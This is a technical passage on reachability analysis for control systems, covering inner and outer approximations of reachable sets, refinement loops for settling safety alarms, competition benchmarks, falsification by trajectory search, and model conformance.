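Goubault and Putot define their robust sets, including the backward ones, with ∀w before ∃u, so the controller may choose its whole control signal knowing the whole disturbance in advance. This is reasonable for the cannon, because a gunner can weigh the bullet before aiming, but a drone pilot cannot know the next minute's gusts. Goubault and Putot point out that definitions in control theory usually have the opposite order, which gives a stronger guarantee.

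Reversing the order can instead make the condition too strict. Suppose the point with wind must pass through a gap between the heights −0.5 and 0.5 after two seconds. A controller that is given the wind in advance succeeds from any height between −1.5 and 1.5, because it can climb or dive by 2 units in that time while the strongest opposing wind pushes the point back by only 1. A controller that fixes its steering in advance and never adjusts it fails from every start, because the wind can shift the point by 1 unit either way and the gap is only 1 unit high.

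If the controller can check its height once, after one second, that makes up for not knowing the wind. In the final second, the wind can shift the point by up to half a unit either way, so the point just fits through the gap if the controller aims for the middle. It can do that from any height between −1 and 1. To be within that range at the check despite the wind, it must first aim for a height between −0.5 and 0.5, which it can do from any start between −1.5 and 1.5.

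*Basics of Reachability Analysis* calls a reachable set maxmin if the controller knows the whole disturbance in advance, and minmax if it commits to a control without knowing any of it. The minmax set lies inside the maxmin set. Letting the controller revise its plan at intermediate times can only enlarge the minmax set and shrink the maxmin set, which shrinks because the controller then knows the disturbance only up to the next revision. For forward sets of linear systems in continuous time, the two sets become equal in the limit of continuous feedback, provided that the sets of permitted initial states, controls and disturbances are convex and bounded and the initial set is large enough.

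An inner approximation of the backward minmax set therefore proves that the goal is attainable, though it may leave out many starts from which an agent that responds to what it observes would succeed. An inner approximation of the maxmin set may include starts from which only an agent that knows the disturbance in advance would succeed. Goubault and Putot compute an inner approximation of the minmax set by trying a finite list of control signals. For each signal, they find starts from which it reaches the goal under every disturbance, then remove those from which some disturbance could lead it into the unsafe set. The union of the remaining starts over all the signals is the inner approximation, and adding signals to the list can only enlarge it.

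The stricter kind of set is usually empty if the target is a single point and the arrival time is fixed. In their later work on quantified problems, Goubault and Putot therefore allow some tolerance in time or space. Their steered vehicle moves forward at speed 1, and a disturbance changes this speed by up to 0.01. After half a second, the disturbance has shifted the vehicle by up to 0.005 either way, so no choice of start and steering brings it to the same forward position every time. If the vehicle may pass the position at any moment within the half second, they prove that it can reach every forward position from −0.095 to 0.590 and none below −0.1 or above 0.605. In this formula the start is chosen before the disturbance, so the same start must work for every disturbance, unlike in the raft example.

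They also give the formula ∀x₀ ∃u ∀w ∃t for a vehicle whose starting position x₀ is known only to lie in some set. The controller can observe x₀ before choosing u, but not the disturbance w. If it could not observe x₀ either, ∃u would have to come first. To keep an inner approximation valid for any such formula, the method overestimates the effect of every quantity marked ∀ and underestimates the effect of every quantity marked ∃.

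Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game. The disturbance may react to past and present control inputs, but not to future ones. Such a rule for reacting is called a non-anticipative strategy. The method computes the value of the game for each starting state, and a positive value means that the controller can reach the goal whatever strategy the disturbance follows. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects earlier theorems that also counted a value of zero as a win for the controller.

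In their counterexample, a point moves forward at speed 1 while its sideways velocity is a + b. The controller picks a and the disturbance picks b, each between −1 and 1. The goal is a single point straight ahead, and the value at the start is zero. The disturbance's strategy depends only on what the controller does at the first instant. If the controller begins by pushing left, the disturbance pushes left at full strength from then on, and otherwise it pushes right at full strength. To end on the centre line, the controller would have to push the opposite way at full strength the whole time, which its first move has already ruled out. It therefore misses the goal, though it could hit any disc around the goal, however small. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about this immediately. They recommend defining goals as open sets, which exclude their own boundary, and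 counting a start as a win for the controller only if its value is strictly positive.

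## Refining inner and outer bounds until an alarm is settled

If an alarm is still undecided, a verifier can keep recomputing the outer approximation O and the inner approximation I more accurately until either O no longer meets the unsafe set L or I meets L. This usually works, but for one kind of unsafe set the verifier could go on refining forever.

### Splitting an interval

In the example y = x² − x, with x between 2 and 3, the slope method gave O = [1.25, 6.25] and I = [2.25, 5.25]. The alarms for y ≥ 6.1 and y ≥ 5.5 stayed undecided. The bounds are loose because the slope varies from 3 to 5 over the interval. It varies less on a shorter interval, so we split [2, 3] at 2.5 and apply the method to each half.

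The midpoint of the upper half is x = 2.75, where y = 4.8125. The slope across this half is between 4 and 5, and x is at most 0.25 from the midpoint. The outer interval is therefore 4.8125 ± 1.25, or [3.5625, 6.0625], and the inner interval is 4.8125 ± 1, or [3.8125, 5.8125]. The lower half gives the outer interval [1.8125, 3.8125] and the inner interval [2.0625, 3.5625]. Every reachable value comes from one half or the other, so the two outer intervals together form an outer approximation. The two inner intervals together form an inner approximation, because every value in them is reachable.

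A single cut settles both alarms. The top of O is now 6.0625, so y ≥ 6.1 is unreachable and that alarm was spurious. The top of I is 5.8125, so the system can reach y ≥ 5.5 and that alarm is true.

The inner intervals leave a gap between 3.5625 and 3.8125. Since y changes continuously with x, it also takes every value in the gap, so the verifier can fill it. Filling gaps this way works only for a single variable. In the plane, two inner sets could lie on opposite sides of a ring-shaped reachable set, with only unreachable states on the straight line between them.

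Further cuts bring the tops closer together. Only the last piece, the one that ends at x = 3, matters for them. If its width is h, its midpoint is 3 − h/2, where y = 6 − 5h/2 + h²/4, and the slope lies between 5 − 2h and 5. Adding h/2 times the largest slope gives the top of O, and adding h/2 times the smallest gives the top of I:

top of O = 6 + h²/4,  top of I = 6 − 3h²/4.

Thresholds between these two numbers are undecided. They fill a band of width h², so halving h makes the band a quarter as wide. Starting from h = 1, we need three halvings to clear the threshold 6.01 and four to confirm 5.99.

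### Unsafe sets that the reachable set only touches

No number of cuts settles the alarm for the unsafe set y ≥ 6. The alarm is true, because x = 3 gives exactly 6, but for every h the top of I is below 6 and the top of O is above it. The alarm for y > 6 is spurious, because that set excludes 6, but cuts can't settle it either, for the same reason. The loop therefore can't distinguish a true alarm from a spurious one here.

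The difficulty is not peculiar to this function. Suppose that a verifier can make O extend at most ε beyond the reachable set R, for any positive ε we like. Suppose also that I contains every state at depth ε or more inside R, meaning that the ball of radius ε around the state lies entirely in R. If there is a gap between R and L, then O misses L as soon as ε is smaller than the gap. If some unsafe state lies at a positive depth inside R, then I contains that state once ε is no larger than the depth. The loop can run forever only if there is no gap and no unsafe state in the interior of R, so that L at most touches the boundary of R. (This includes sets R that have no interior at all, such as the diagonal in the example of the two valves.)

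For linear systems, Wetzlinger similarly states that the method can meet any error bound greater than zero, so it can settle any safety specification that does not require the exact reachable set.

Exact touching requires a coincidence between the unsafe set and the numbers in the model, and a slight change to either removes it. If the designer lowers the threshold from 6 to 5.999, five halvings confirm the alarm. This proves only that y comes within a thousandth of 6, but few engineers know their limits more precisely than that. Near misses cause more trouble in practice. While the loop is running, the verifier cannot distinguish an unsafe set that R touches from one that R misses by a millionth, so it needs a rule for giving up.

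Some test problems are designed to include near misses. Althoff, Forets and colleagues (2025) describe one in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, where heat spreads through a block from a warm corner and the task is to find the highest temperature at the centre. They check a proposed maximum by asking two reachability questions, whether the system can reach that temperature and whether it can reach one higher by a small amount such as 10⁻⁴. The maximum is confirmed if the first is reachable and the second is not, so a verifier has to locate the edge of the reachable set from both inside and outside.

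### A loop for linear systems

Splitting the set of starting values takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. Halving the range of each of ten variables produces 1,024 pieces. Wetzlinger and colleagues instead keep the initial set whole and control accuracy by adjusting the time step and the complexity of the shapes. Their five-step loop is for linear systems, ẋ = Ax + Bu + p, where A and B are fixed matrices, p is a fixed vector, and the initial state and the input u are uncertain.

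1. Choose a first error bound ε with the help of a few simulated trajectories.
2. Compute O so that it extends at most ε beyond R.
3. Compute I by removing from O every state that is closer than ε to the outside of O.
4. Compare O and I with the unsafe sets, and stop if they prove the system safe or the alarm true.
5. Otherwise choose a smaller ε and return to step 2.

Although R is unknown, the algorithm can bound the distance between O and R in step 2 by adding up upper bounds on all the errors it introduces. These errors come from the curvature of the trajectories, the uncertain inputs, and the use of zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes described by a centre and a list of vectors. The list grows with every step, so the algorithm occasionally replaces some of the vectors with a box that is slightly too large.

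Some of these errors affect only one time step, while others persist in all later ones. The algorithm allots the persistent errors a budget proportional to the elapsed time. If the errors of the next step would exceed the allowed amount, it halves the step. That halves the step's share of the budget but cuts the persistent error from the inputs to roughly a quarter, so a short enough step always stays within the budget. The algorithm can avoid the error from simplifying the zonotopes by leaving them as they are. Wetzlinger and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that step 2 finishes in finite time for every ε greater than zero.

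The comparisons in step 4 also measure how far each set is from settling the alarm, and step 5 uses these distances to choose the next ε. Suppose a system with one state variable can reach [2, 6] at some moment, and the unsafe set L is y ≥ 5.5. With ε = 1, the algorithm might return O = [1.8, 6.2], which gives I = [2.8, 5.2]. O extends 0.7 into L and I stops 0.3 short of it, so the smaller distance, 0.3, becomes the new ε. If the second round returns O = [1.9, 6.1], then I = [2.2, 5.8], which meets L and proves the alarm true.

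These distances are only estimates of the accuracy required, so the algorithm keeps the new ε between 10% and 90% of the old one. The upper limit ensures that ε tends to zero, and the lower limit prevents a jump to an accuracy that would take very long to compute. Reducing ε by a factor of a thousand therefore takes between 3 and 66 rounds. Step 2 is proven to finish, but the loop as a whole may still run forever if R and L only touch.

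Wetzlinger and colleagues first show the inner and outer bounds approaching R for an electric circuit with two state variables, the voltage at a capacitor and the current through a coil. They computed the states that the circuit can reach after two seconds. The computation took 0.26 seconds with ε = 0.04 and 0.55 seconds with ε = 0.01, so four times the accuracy took about twice as long.

### Why the inner step needs a convex set

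Step 3 is an operation called the Minkowski difference. For a set O and the ball B of radius ε around the origin, it is

O ⊖ B = {s : every point within ε of s is in O}.

If R is convex and includes its own boundary, and O extends at most ε beyond R, then removing a layer of thickness ε from O leaves only reachable states.

To prove this, suppose that some state s in O ⊖ B is unreachable. Let p be the point of R nearest to s, and consider the plane through p perpendicular to the line from p to s. Because R is convex, all of it lies on this plane or on the side away from s. Let q be the point a distance ε from s, directly away from p. Every point within ε of s is in O, so q is in O. But the distance from q to the plane is ε plus the distance from s to p, so q is more than ε away from every state in R. This contradicts the guarantee that O extends at most ε beyond R, so s must be reachable.

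Without convexity the conclusion can be false. Let R contain only −1 and 1, as when a switch selects one of two starting positions, and let ε = 1. Every number from −2 to 2 is within 1 of a reachable number, so O = [−2, 2] satisfies the error bound. The Minkowski difference is [−1, 1], but only its two endpoints are reachable. The proof fails because moving away from one reachable state can lead toward another. From s = 0, a move of length 1 away from −1 ends at 1, which is also reachable. If the unsafe set were [−0.5, 0.5], the verifier would report a spurious alarm as true.

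The reachable set of a linear system at a single moment is convex if the initial set and the input set are. Wetzlinger and colleagues assume convex sets throughout. However, the error bound in their loop compares O with all the states the system reaches during a whole time step, and these may not form a convex set, as with the point that moves around a circle. The proof above does not cover this case. It does apply if the verifier performs step 3 at single moments, for which Wetzlinger and colleagues also derive an error bound. A later algorithm of theirs uses inner approximations at single moments to check for overlap with a general convex unsafe set.

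There is no closed formula for subtracting a ball from a zonotope, so Wetzlinger and colleagues subtract a cross-polytope that contains the ball. A cross-polytope is a diamond in the plane and an octahedron in space, and in n dimensions it has only 2n corners, whereas a cube has 2ⁿ. Subtracting a larger shape removes more states, so the result is still an inner approximation. But the corners of the cross-polytope lie √n times the ball's radius from the center. To keep I within ε of R, the algorithm therefore has to compute O with the bound ε/√n, which is a tenth of ε when there are 100 state variables.

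The inner approximation also takes up most of the loop's computation time. The time for one outer approximation grows with the cube of the number of state variables. Wetzlinger and colleagues' bound for the entire loop grows with the seventh power, because the checks on I require solving large optimization problems. They therefore suggest computing I only for the time steps where O has failed to prove safety.

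### Results on competition benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition where developers compare their reachability tools. Wetzlinger and colleagues ran their loop on ten problems from the 2021 edition. The models have between 48 and 1,000 state variables and describe heat flow, a vibrating beam, an eight-storey hospital building and a module of the International Space Station. The loop correctly classified eight of the problems as safe and two as unsafe, taking at most four rounds on each.

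Both unsafe problems use the space-station model. The three inputs are uncertain but constant in one problem, and may vary over time in the other. Each version of the model also has a safe problem. The table gives the computing times, along with the best times of three other tools in the competition.

| Space-station problem | Loop | Rounds | CORA | JuliaReach | SpaceEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
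| Constant inputs, safe | 4.3 s | 1 | 1.3 s | 1.4 s | 29 s |
| Constant inputs, unsafe | 10 s | 4 | 0.072 s | 1.4 s | 29 s |
| Varying inputs, safe | 75 s | 2 | 59 s | 10 s | 49 s |
| Varying inputs, unsafe | 191 s | 3 | 38 s | 10 s | 48 s |

The loop looks slow on the unsafe problems, but the other tools had an easier task. They only tested whether they failed to verify the specification, which Wetzlinger and colleagues call considerably easier than proving that the system can violate it. A tool that returned the entire state space as its outer approximation would pass this test at once. JuliaReach and SpaceEx took almost the same time for the unsafe problems as for the safe ones, as one would expect if they computed O in the same way and only the result of the final check differed. CORA was much faster on the unsafe problem with constant inputs than on the safe one, probably because a coarse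 O is enough to raise an alarm.

The times on the safe problems are not comparable either. The loop chooses its own settings, but experts tuned the other tools' settings for each problem, and the table leaves out the time they spent doing so.

A later algorithm by Wetzlinger and colleagues computes upper and lower bounds on a weighted sum of the state variables and compares them with a limit. It took 0.16 seconds for each of the two unsafe problems. It is faster mainly because it does not construct the sets, since the shape of R in other directions does not matter when the specification limits only one quantity. The lower bound comes from trajectories the system can follow, so the algorithm needs no Minkowski difference and can return a violating trajectory along with the verdict.

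An unsafe set with several sides takes more work because the direction that matters is not known in advance. The later algorithm looks for a direction in which R and L are separate. If it finds one using the upper bounds, the system is safe at that moment. Meanwhile, it collects reachable states that lie far out in the directions it has tried, and if their convex hull meets L, the alarm is true. With inexact bounds, the search can also reach a point where trying more directions cannot give either result. The algorithm tests for this and shortens the time step if it happens.

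Wetzlinger and colleagues tried this version on a model of a quadcopter that has to fly through a 15-metre tunnel full of obstacles in ten seconds. With a small disturbance, the algorithm proved the planned flight safe in 0.51 seconds. When they doubled the disturbance, the algorithm took 2.9 seconds to prove that a collision was possible. In a second task, where the quadcopter has to avoid a moving person, the safe case took 0.94 seconds and the unsafe one 0.64 seconds.

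### Tests that require both verdicts

Developers have little reason to compute inner approximations if a competition counts failure to verify an unsafe problem as success. More recent editions include more demanding problems. For the 2025 competition, the organisers generated random linear systems with 10 to 1,000 state variables on the evaluation server, so that no developer could tune a tool to them. To make a safe problem, the generator computes an outer approximation and places unsafe sets at its border. A looser outer approximation leaves more room between the unsafe sets and R, which makes the problem easier. To make an unsafe problem, the generator computes an inner approximation and attaches unsafe sets to it. The organisers therefore know the right answer in both cases without knowing R.

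Two tools took part, CORA and JuliaReach. Wetzlinger and colleagues had built their algorithms into CORA, which ran a fully automated verifier and finished all five problem sizes, taking from 7.6 seconds for 10 state variables to 396 seconds for 1,000. JuliaReach used a simpler loop that started with a time step of 0.01, halved it after every inconclusive result and stopped once the step fell below 10⁻⁵. It took 13.9 seconds for 10 variables and 2,989 seconds for 1,000. Althoff and colleagues list no JuliaReach time for 50 or 100 variables.

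The competition still includes problems that are presumed unsafe but have not been proved so. One group models a spacecraft that approaches another and may have to abort the manoeuvre. An early analysis in discrete time indicated that it is safe to abort up to about 250 minutes into the flight. The organisers added two problems with later aborts and called them "presumably unsafe". The model switches between control modes, so a loop for a single linear equation does not apply to it directly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) again lists only CORA and JuliaReach as participants, with eight benchmark problems.

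### Nonlinear systems

The flow of a nonlinear system can bend a convex initial set into a shape that is no longer convex, so peeling a layer off O is not a safe way to obtain I. Chen and colleagues use the backward dynamics instead. They describe the initial set by polynomial inequalities, pᵢ(x) ≤ 0. A state z is reachable at time t exactly if following the equation backward from z for a time t leads into the initial set. If β(z) is the state where this backward trajectory ends, then

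R(t) = {z : pᵢ(β(z)) ≤ 0 for every i}.

There is usually no formula for β, so Chen and colleagues enclose it in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. They obtain it at little extra cost from the forward computation, by reversing the sign of time in the polynomial and reusing the error bound. The result is a polynomial qᵢ and two constants ℓᵢ and uᵢ with

qᵢ(z) + ℓᵢ ≤ pᵢ(β(z)) < qᵢ(z) + uᵢ.

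The states for which every qᵢ(z) + ℓᵢ is at most zero include all of R(t), so they give an outer approximation. Keeping the same polynomials and replacing each ℓᵢ with uᵢ gives the candidate for I. In a jet engine model that starts from a small triangle of states, ℓᵢ and uᵢ differed by less than 0.000003 for each side of the triangle after 0.04 units of time.

The method has to check that the candidate region is connected, because some states in it could satisfy the inequalities without being reachable. The second inequality is meant to ensure that a state's backward trajectory lies inside the initial set, but it relies on an error interval that is guaranteed only for states in the computed outer set. The candidate region is part of a larger box around that set, so a separate patch elsewhere in the box could contain unreachable states that satisfy the inequalities.

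Deciding whether a region defined by polynomial inequalities is connected is intractable in general, so Chen and colleagues test a stronger condition. They look for a star point, which can be joined to every other point of the region by a straight line that stays inside the region. Any region with a star point is connected. For the jet engine, they took the point (0.95, 0.95) near the middle of the initial triangle and followed it forward to about (0.829, 1.017). A constraint solver proved that the resulting point is a star point of the candidate region. They then followed it backward with the Taylor model, and the whole resulting interval lay inside the initial triangle. This proves that the star point is reachable, and with it the whole region.

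The tests covered nine nonlinear systems with two to seven state variables, each started from a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in higher dimensions) and from an ellipsoid. Accuracy is measured by dividing the width of the inner approximation I by the width of the outer approximation O along each axis and taking the smallest ratio. A ratio of 1 means the two sets are equally wide along every axis.

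| System | Variables | Time reached | Ratio from simplex | Ratio from ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Rössler | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rössler | 3 | 1.6 | failed | failed |
| Lorenz | 3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Shimizu-Morioka | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Shimizu-Morioka | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Coupled Van der Pol | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
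| Biological model | 7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The method found an inner approximation in 26 of 28 runs, which took between 16 seconds and about ten and a half minutes. The width of the inner set relative to the outer one falls quickly in the three chaotic systems, Rössler, Lorenz and Shimizu-Morioka, where small differences between starting states grow fast. For the Rössler system, the method produced an inner set half as wide as the outer one at time 1.5, but none at time 1.6. A verifier that could confirm an alarm at one moment might therefore be unable to confirm a similar one slightly later.

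Chen and colleagues chose the time step and polynomial degree by hand, not with a loop that adjusts them until an alarm is settled. Such a loop would not have the guarantee that exists for linear systems. Wetzlinger found that for many nonlinear systems, shortening the time step past a certain point stops improving the outer approximation, because other errors in the set computation outweigh the gain. A verifier that only keeps halving the step may therefore stop making progress on an alarm even though R and L overlap by a wide margin.

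Splitting the initial set, as with x² − x, can still help, because the equation is closer to linear on each small piece. The added computing time depends on the number of variables. Halving the biological model's initial set along all seven axes gives up to 128 pieces, and if each took as long as the whole simplex did, one round of refinement would take more than 22 hours.

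## A trajectory or a set as witness, and the model behind it

A single trajectory that enters the unsafe set proves that an alarm is true. Simulating a trajectory often takes a fraction of a second and is usually much faster than computing an inner approximation. An engineer who only wants to confirm an alarm could therefore skip the inner approximation and search for an unsafe trajectory, a method called falsification.

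### Searching for a bad trajectory

Random simulation is slow to find rare violations, so most falsifiers measure how close each trajectory comes to the unsafe set and use that number to decide what to try next. Abbas and Fainekos (2011), in *Linear Hybrid System Falsification Through Descent*, call this number the robustness of the trajectory. For a start x₀, a time limit T and an unsafe set L, it is

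f(x₀) = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of the distance from φ(t; x₀) to L.

If L includes its own boundary, a trajectory with zero robustness is a violation. The falsifier therefore makes f as small as it can. A common method is simulated annealing, which usually moves to starts with lower robustness but occasionally accepts a higher value to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum.

Abbas and Fainekos speed up the search by using the system's equations. In a linear system ẋ = Ax + b, moving the start by d moves the state at time t by e^(At)d. Suppose a trajectory is closest to L at time t*, and moving its state at that time by d′ would bring it closer. The algorithm then moves the start by e^(−At*)d′, provided the new start is still in the initial set. They tried this on an electrical transmission line model with 81 state variables, where the voltage at the far end must not overshoot too much. The algorithm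 turned a safe trajectory into one that violates this requirement.

If the initial and unsafe sets are convex, then for any one given moment a solver either finds an initial state whose trajectory is in L at that moment or shows that there is none. This guarantee does not hold when the search has to cover all moments or a system that switches between modes.

A falsifier may not need equations. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a decision tree on simulated trajectories to identify which initial states and inputs lead to low robustness. Their tool, FlexiFal, then runs more simulations in the most dangerous region the tree identifies. In a model of cars with adaptive cruise control, 2,000 random simulations produced no crash, while the tree-guided search found a crash in all ten attempts, taking 1.5 seconds on average. FlexiFal found violations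 in 33 of 37 test problems.

### Reachable sets with no thickness

A search for trajectories can also succeed when the inner approximation is empty. Suppose one state variable has no uncertainty, such as a clock that shows the same time on every trajectory. If x can be anything from 2 to 6 when the clock shows 3, the reachable set at that moment is a line segment in the plane.

Wetzlinger and colleagues' loop removes a layer of thickness ε from the outer approximation O. Around a line segment, O is at most 2ε thick, so nothing is left unless O extends the full ε on both sides of the segment. A smaller ε doesn't help, because O becomes thinner too. If the unsafe set is x ≥ 5.5, the loop may never confirm that the system can reach it, but a single simulation that ends at x = 5.7 confirms it.

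Treating the variables differently can sometimes make an inner approximation usable. Goubault and Putot's method for the quadrotor also works here, with an inner interval for x and an outer one for the clock. The method is less useful when the reachable set is flat in a slanted direction. In the two-valve example, the outer interval for the second valve covers its whole range, so the two intervals together give little information about which pairs of positions are possible.

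### What a set adds

A failed search doesn't show whether the alarm is real or false. Bhatia and Frazzoli (2008), in *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems*, discuss this problem for rapidly exploring random trees, which grow a branching set of trajectories toward randomly chosen points. If a violation exists, such a search finds one with probability 1, but only if it has unlimited time.

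One proposed search for linear systems in discrete time always ends with a definite result. It divides the state space into small cells and holds back some of the available input. Suppose the system x(i+1) = 0.5x(i) + u(i) starts at 0 and allows inputs between −1 and 1, but the search uses only inputs between −0.9 and 0.9. If it finds a trajectory that ends at 1.23, the input held back allows the last input to change by up to 0.1 in either direction, so the system can end anywhere from 1.13 to 1.33. If the cell containing 1.23 is at most 0.1 wide, it lies within this range, so this one trajectory proves that the whole cell is reachable. Together, such cells form an inner approximation.

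If the search finds no violation, inputs up to 0.9 cannot cause one, except possibly at the very edge of what they can reach. The system may still be unsafe, because its inputs can go up to 1. For example, suppose the unsafe set is x ≥ 1.9. Inputs up to 0.9 keep x below 1.8, but inputs up to 1 can bring it as close to 2 as we like. The next round allows stronger inputs and uses smaller cells. With inputs up to 0.96, x can exceed 1.9, and the search will find a violation.

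An engineer who has to repair a system also wants to know how much of the initial set is dangerous, which a single trajectory doesn't show. Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff (2020), in *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets*, extract this information from an outer approximation. Their method keeps track of which start leads to which part of the set. In one example, a nonlinear oscillator with two state variables starts at x₁ = −1 + 0.2α₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.2α₂, where α₁ and α₂ lie between −1 and 1. After one second, x₁ + 2x₂ must not exceed 6.4. Their computed set, with rounded coefficients, gives

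x₁ + 2x₂ = 5.77 + 0.05α₁ + 0.66α₂ − 0.22α₁² − 0.2α₁α₂ ± 0.59,

where the last term bounds the computation error.

This formula proves that the system is safe from every start with α₂ ≤ 0, which is half of the initial set. Its values are highest near α₁ = −0.34, α₂ = 1, where x₁ + 2x₂ ends between about 5.9 and 7.0, so it does not prove a violation even from there. It does show where to look for one, and Kochdumper and colleagues report a trajectory that exceeds the limit.

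Finding the violation took 0.12 seconds, compared with an average of 0.38 seconds for simulated annealing in the falsification tool S-TaLiRo. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the times were 0.13 and 10.4 seconds. But the shorter times cover only the search for the worst start within a reachable set that the verifier has already computed. The method is therefore most useful when the verifier has computed the set anyway, or when there are several questions to answer. For example, Kochdumper and colleagues looked for the largest box of starts from which the oscillator is guaranteed to stay within the limit. This took 0.13 seconds with the stored set and 172 seconds with the previous approach, which repeats the reachability analysis for every box it tries.

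Falsifiers can also outline a dangerous region. In a model of an F-16 aircraft, FlexiFal needed 400 simulations and 513 seconds to find one crash into the ground. Finding 50 crashes took only 500 simulations and 650 seconds, because most of the effort went into locating the region. These crashes suggest how large the region is, but they don't prove that the trajectories between them also crash.

### Using an outer approximation to guide the search

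In a system that switches between modes, the falsifier also has to find a sequence of modes that leads to the unsafe set. Abbas and Fainekos studied an object that moves across a grid of 16 squares and follows a different equation in each. Nobody knew whether it could reach a small unsafe region in one of the squares. They compared their search with SpaceEx, which computes an outer approximation, and ran SpaceEx at several levels of precision. They point out that SpaceEx could have settled the question only by proving the object safe.

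An inconclusive outer approximation still narrows the search for a trajectory into the unsafe set. *Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Symbolic Reachability and Trajectory Splicing* (Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, 2019) uses it to list the sequences of modes that might lead there. For each sequence, an optimizer takes one piece of trajectory per mode and adjusts the pieces until the end of each meets the start of the next. The outer approximation limits where each piece can start and how long it can last.

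With the limits, the optimizer found at least one violation in all 19 test problems, compared with only 7 without them. The table shows some of the results.

| Problem | Candidate sequences | Confirmed with limits | Confirmed without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Navigation 3 | 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Navigation 4 | 969 | 6 | 2 |
| Navigation 9 | 29 | 3 | 4 |
| Vehicle platoon 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
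| Filtered oscillator 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

In Navigation 3, the optimizer tried 231 candidates before it confirmed one, and the process took about ten hours. The remaining candidates may be spurious, but the optimizer's failure to confirm them doesn't prove it. In Navigation 1, the optimizer with limits missed a sequence that the one without limits confirmed. The limits also slowed the search there from 8 seconds to 55. They make the search space smaller but the optimization problem more complicated, so they don't always help.

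### Errors in simulated trajectories

A simulated trajectory is itself an approximation, so it can enter the unsafe set when the true one does not. Suppose a point moves around a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, and every position 1.05 or more from the centre is unsafe. Euler's method, the simplest simulation method, moves the point in a straight line during each time step. Each step multiplies the point's distance from the centre by √(1 + h²), where h is the length of the time step in seconds. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the simulated point is 1.051 from the centre after one second, and so appears unsafe, although the true point never leaves the circle. Shortening the steps to 0.01 seconds delays the false violation until nearly ten seconds have passed.

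Better methods make much smaller errors but rarely eliminate them. Computers also round numbers, usually to about 16 digits, and a chaotic system can magnify the rounding error. Abbas and Fainekos assume that their simulations stay close to the true trajectories.

Bogomolov and colleagues accept a trajectory when the total mismatch between its pieces and the requirements is below 10⁻⁶. This total includes squared distances, so the final state could be almost 0.001 outside the unsafe set. They check only at sampled moments that the trajectory stays within the region where each mode applies, and they ignore deviations smaller than 0.001. These tolerances are harmless if the trajectory goes deep into the unsafe set, but one that barely touches it needs a stricter check.

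Rigorous integration provides that check. At each step it computes a region that is certain to contain the true state despite step error and rounding. If the whole region lies inside the unsafe set at some moment, this proves the violation. The test usually fails when the initial state can vary, but a single initial state and input signal produce only one trajectory, so the region can be small enough to fit.

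A fast simulation can find a promising starting state, and rigorous integration can then check that state alone. In the oscillator example, the error of ±0.59 comes from a computation that covers the whole initial set. A new computation from a single starting state would normally have a smaller error and might prove the violation. Chen and colleagues check their star points in a similar way.

### When the model can do more than the machine

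So far, a witness has only proved something about the model. To prove a machine safe, engineers need a model that can do everything the machine can do. They therefore widen the bounds on wind, friction and other uncertain quantities until the model covers the machine's behaviour. Then

R_machine ⊆ R_model ⊆ O,

so if O misses the unsafe set, the machine is safe. But an inner approximation I is only known to lie inside R_model. A state in I may be reachable only because the bounds are too wide, in which case the alarm is true for the model and spurious for the machine.

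Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, present ConfID, a method that chooses such bounds from measurements. It looks for the smallest bounds that let a given model reproduce every measured run. They want small bounds because wide ones give the model behaviour that the machine lacks.

ConfID derives both an outer and an inner approximation of the model's reachable set, but the inner one relies on adding behaviour to the model. It first replaces the model's equations with linear ones, which are easier to handle. It then gives the original nonlinear model an extra uncertain term that can cancel the linearization error, so the enlarged model can reach everything the linear one can.

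For example, let y = x − 0.1x², with x between −1 and 1. Then y ranges over [−1.1, 0.9]. The linear approximation y = x gives [−1, 1], whose upper end is 0.1 too high. If we add an uncertain term e between 0 and 0.1, the enlarged model y = x − 0.1x² + e can reach [−1.1, 1], so [−1, 1] is a valid inner approximation of its reachable set. This approximation meets the unsafe set y ≥ 0.95, which proves the alarm true for the enlarged model. If the original formula describes the machine exactly, the machine never exceeds 0.9 and the alarm is spurious. In Lützow and colleagues' tests with a simulated quadrotor, the added term made the sets 7% to 30% larger.

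ConfID also comes with a statistical guarantee. With 500 measured runs of a pendulum and five adjustable bounds, the model covers a new run with a probability of at least 95%, at a confidence above 99.9999%. This holds if the measured and new runs are independent samples from the same distribution. No similar guarantee limits how much behaviour the model adds. More measurements don't remove the excess, because the bounds have to cover each new run too, so the smallest sufficient bounds can only stay the same size or grow.

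A witness about the machine must rely only on what the machine can really do. Narrowing the model to starts, inputs and disturbances that engineers have observed is one way to ensure this. Leaving out real behaviour is harmless here, because it can only shrink the reachable set. Kundu and colleagues also narrow their models, for convenience, when they generate training data. Where a model may switch modes at any of several moments, their simulator always switches at the first. Any violation they find this way is also a violation of the full model.

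Narrowing the bounds does not help if the equations themselves are inaccurate. The alternative is to keep the wide bounds and require the violation to happen whatever the uncertain quantities do:

∃x₀ ∃u ∀w ∃t: φ(t; x₀, u, w) is an unsafe state.

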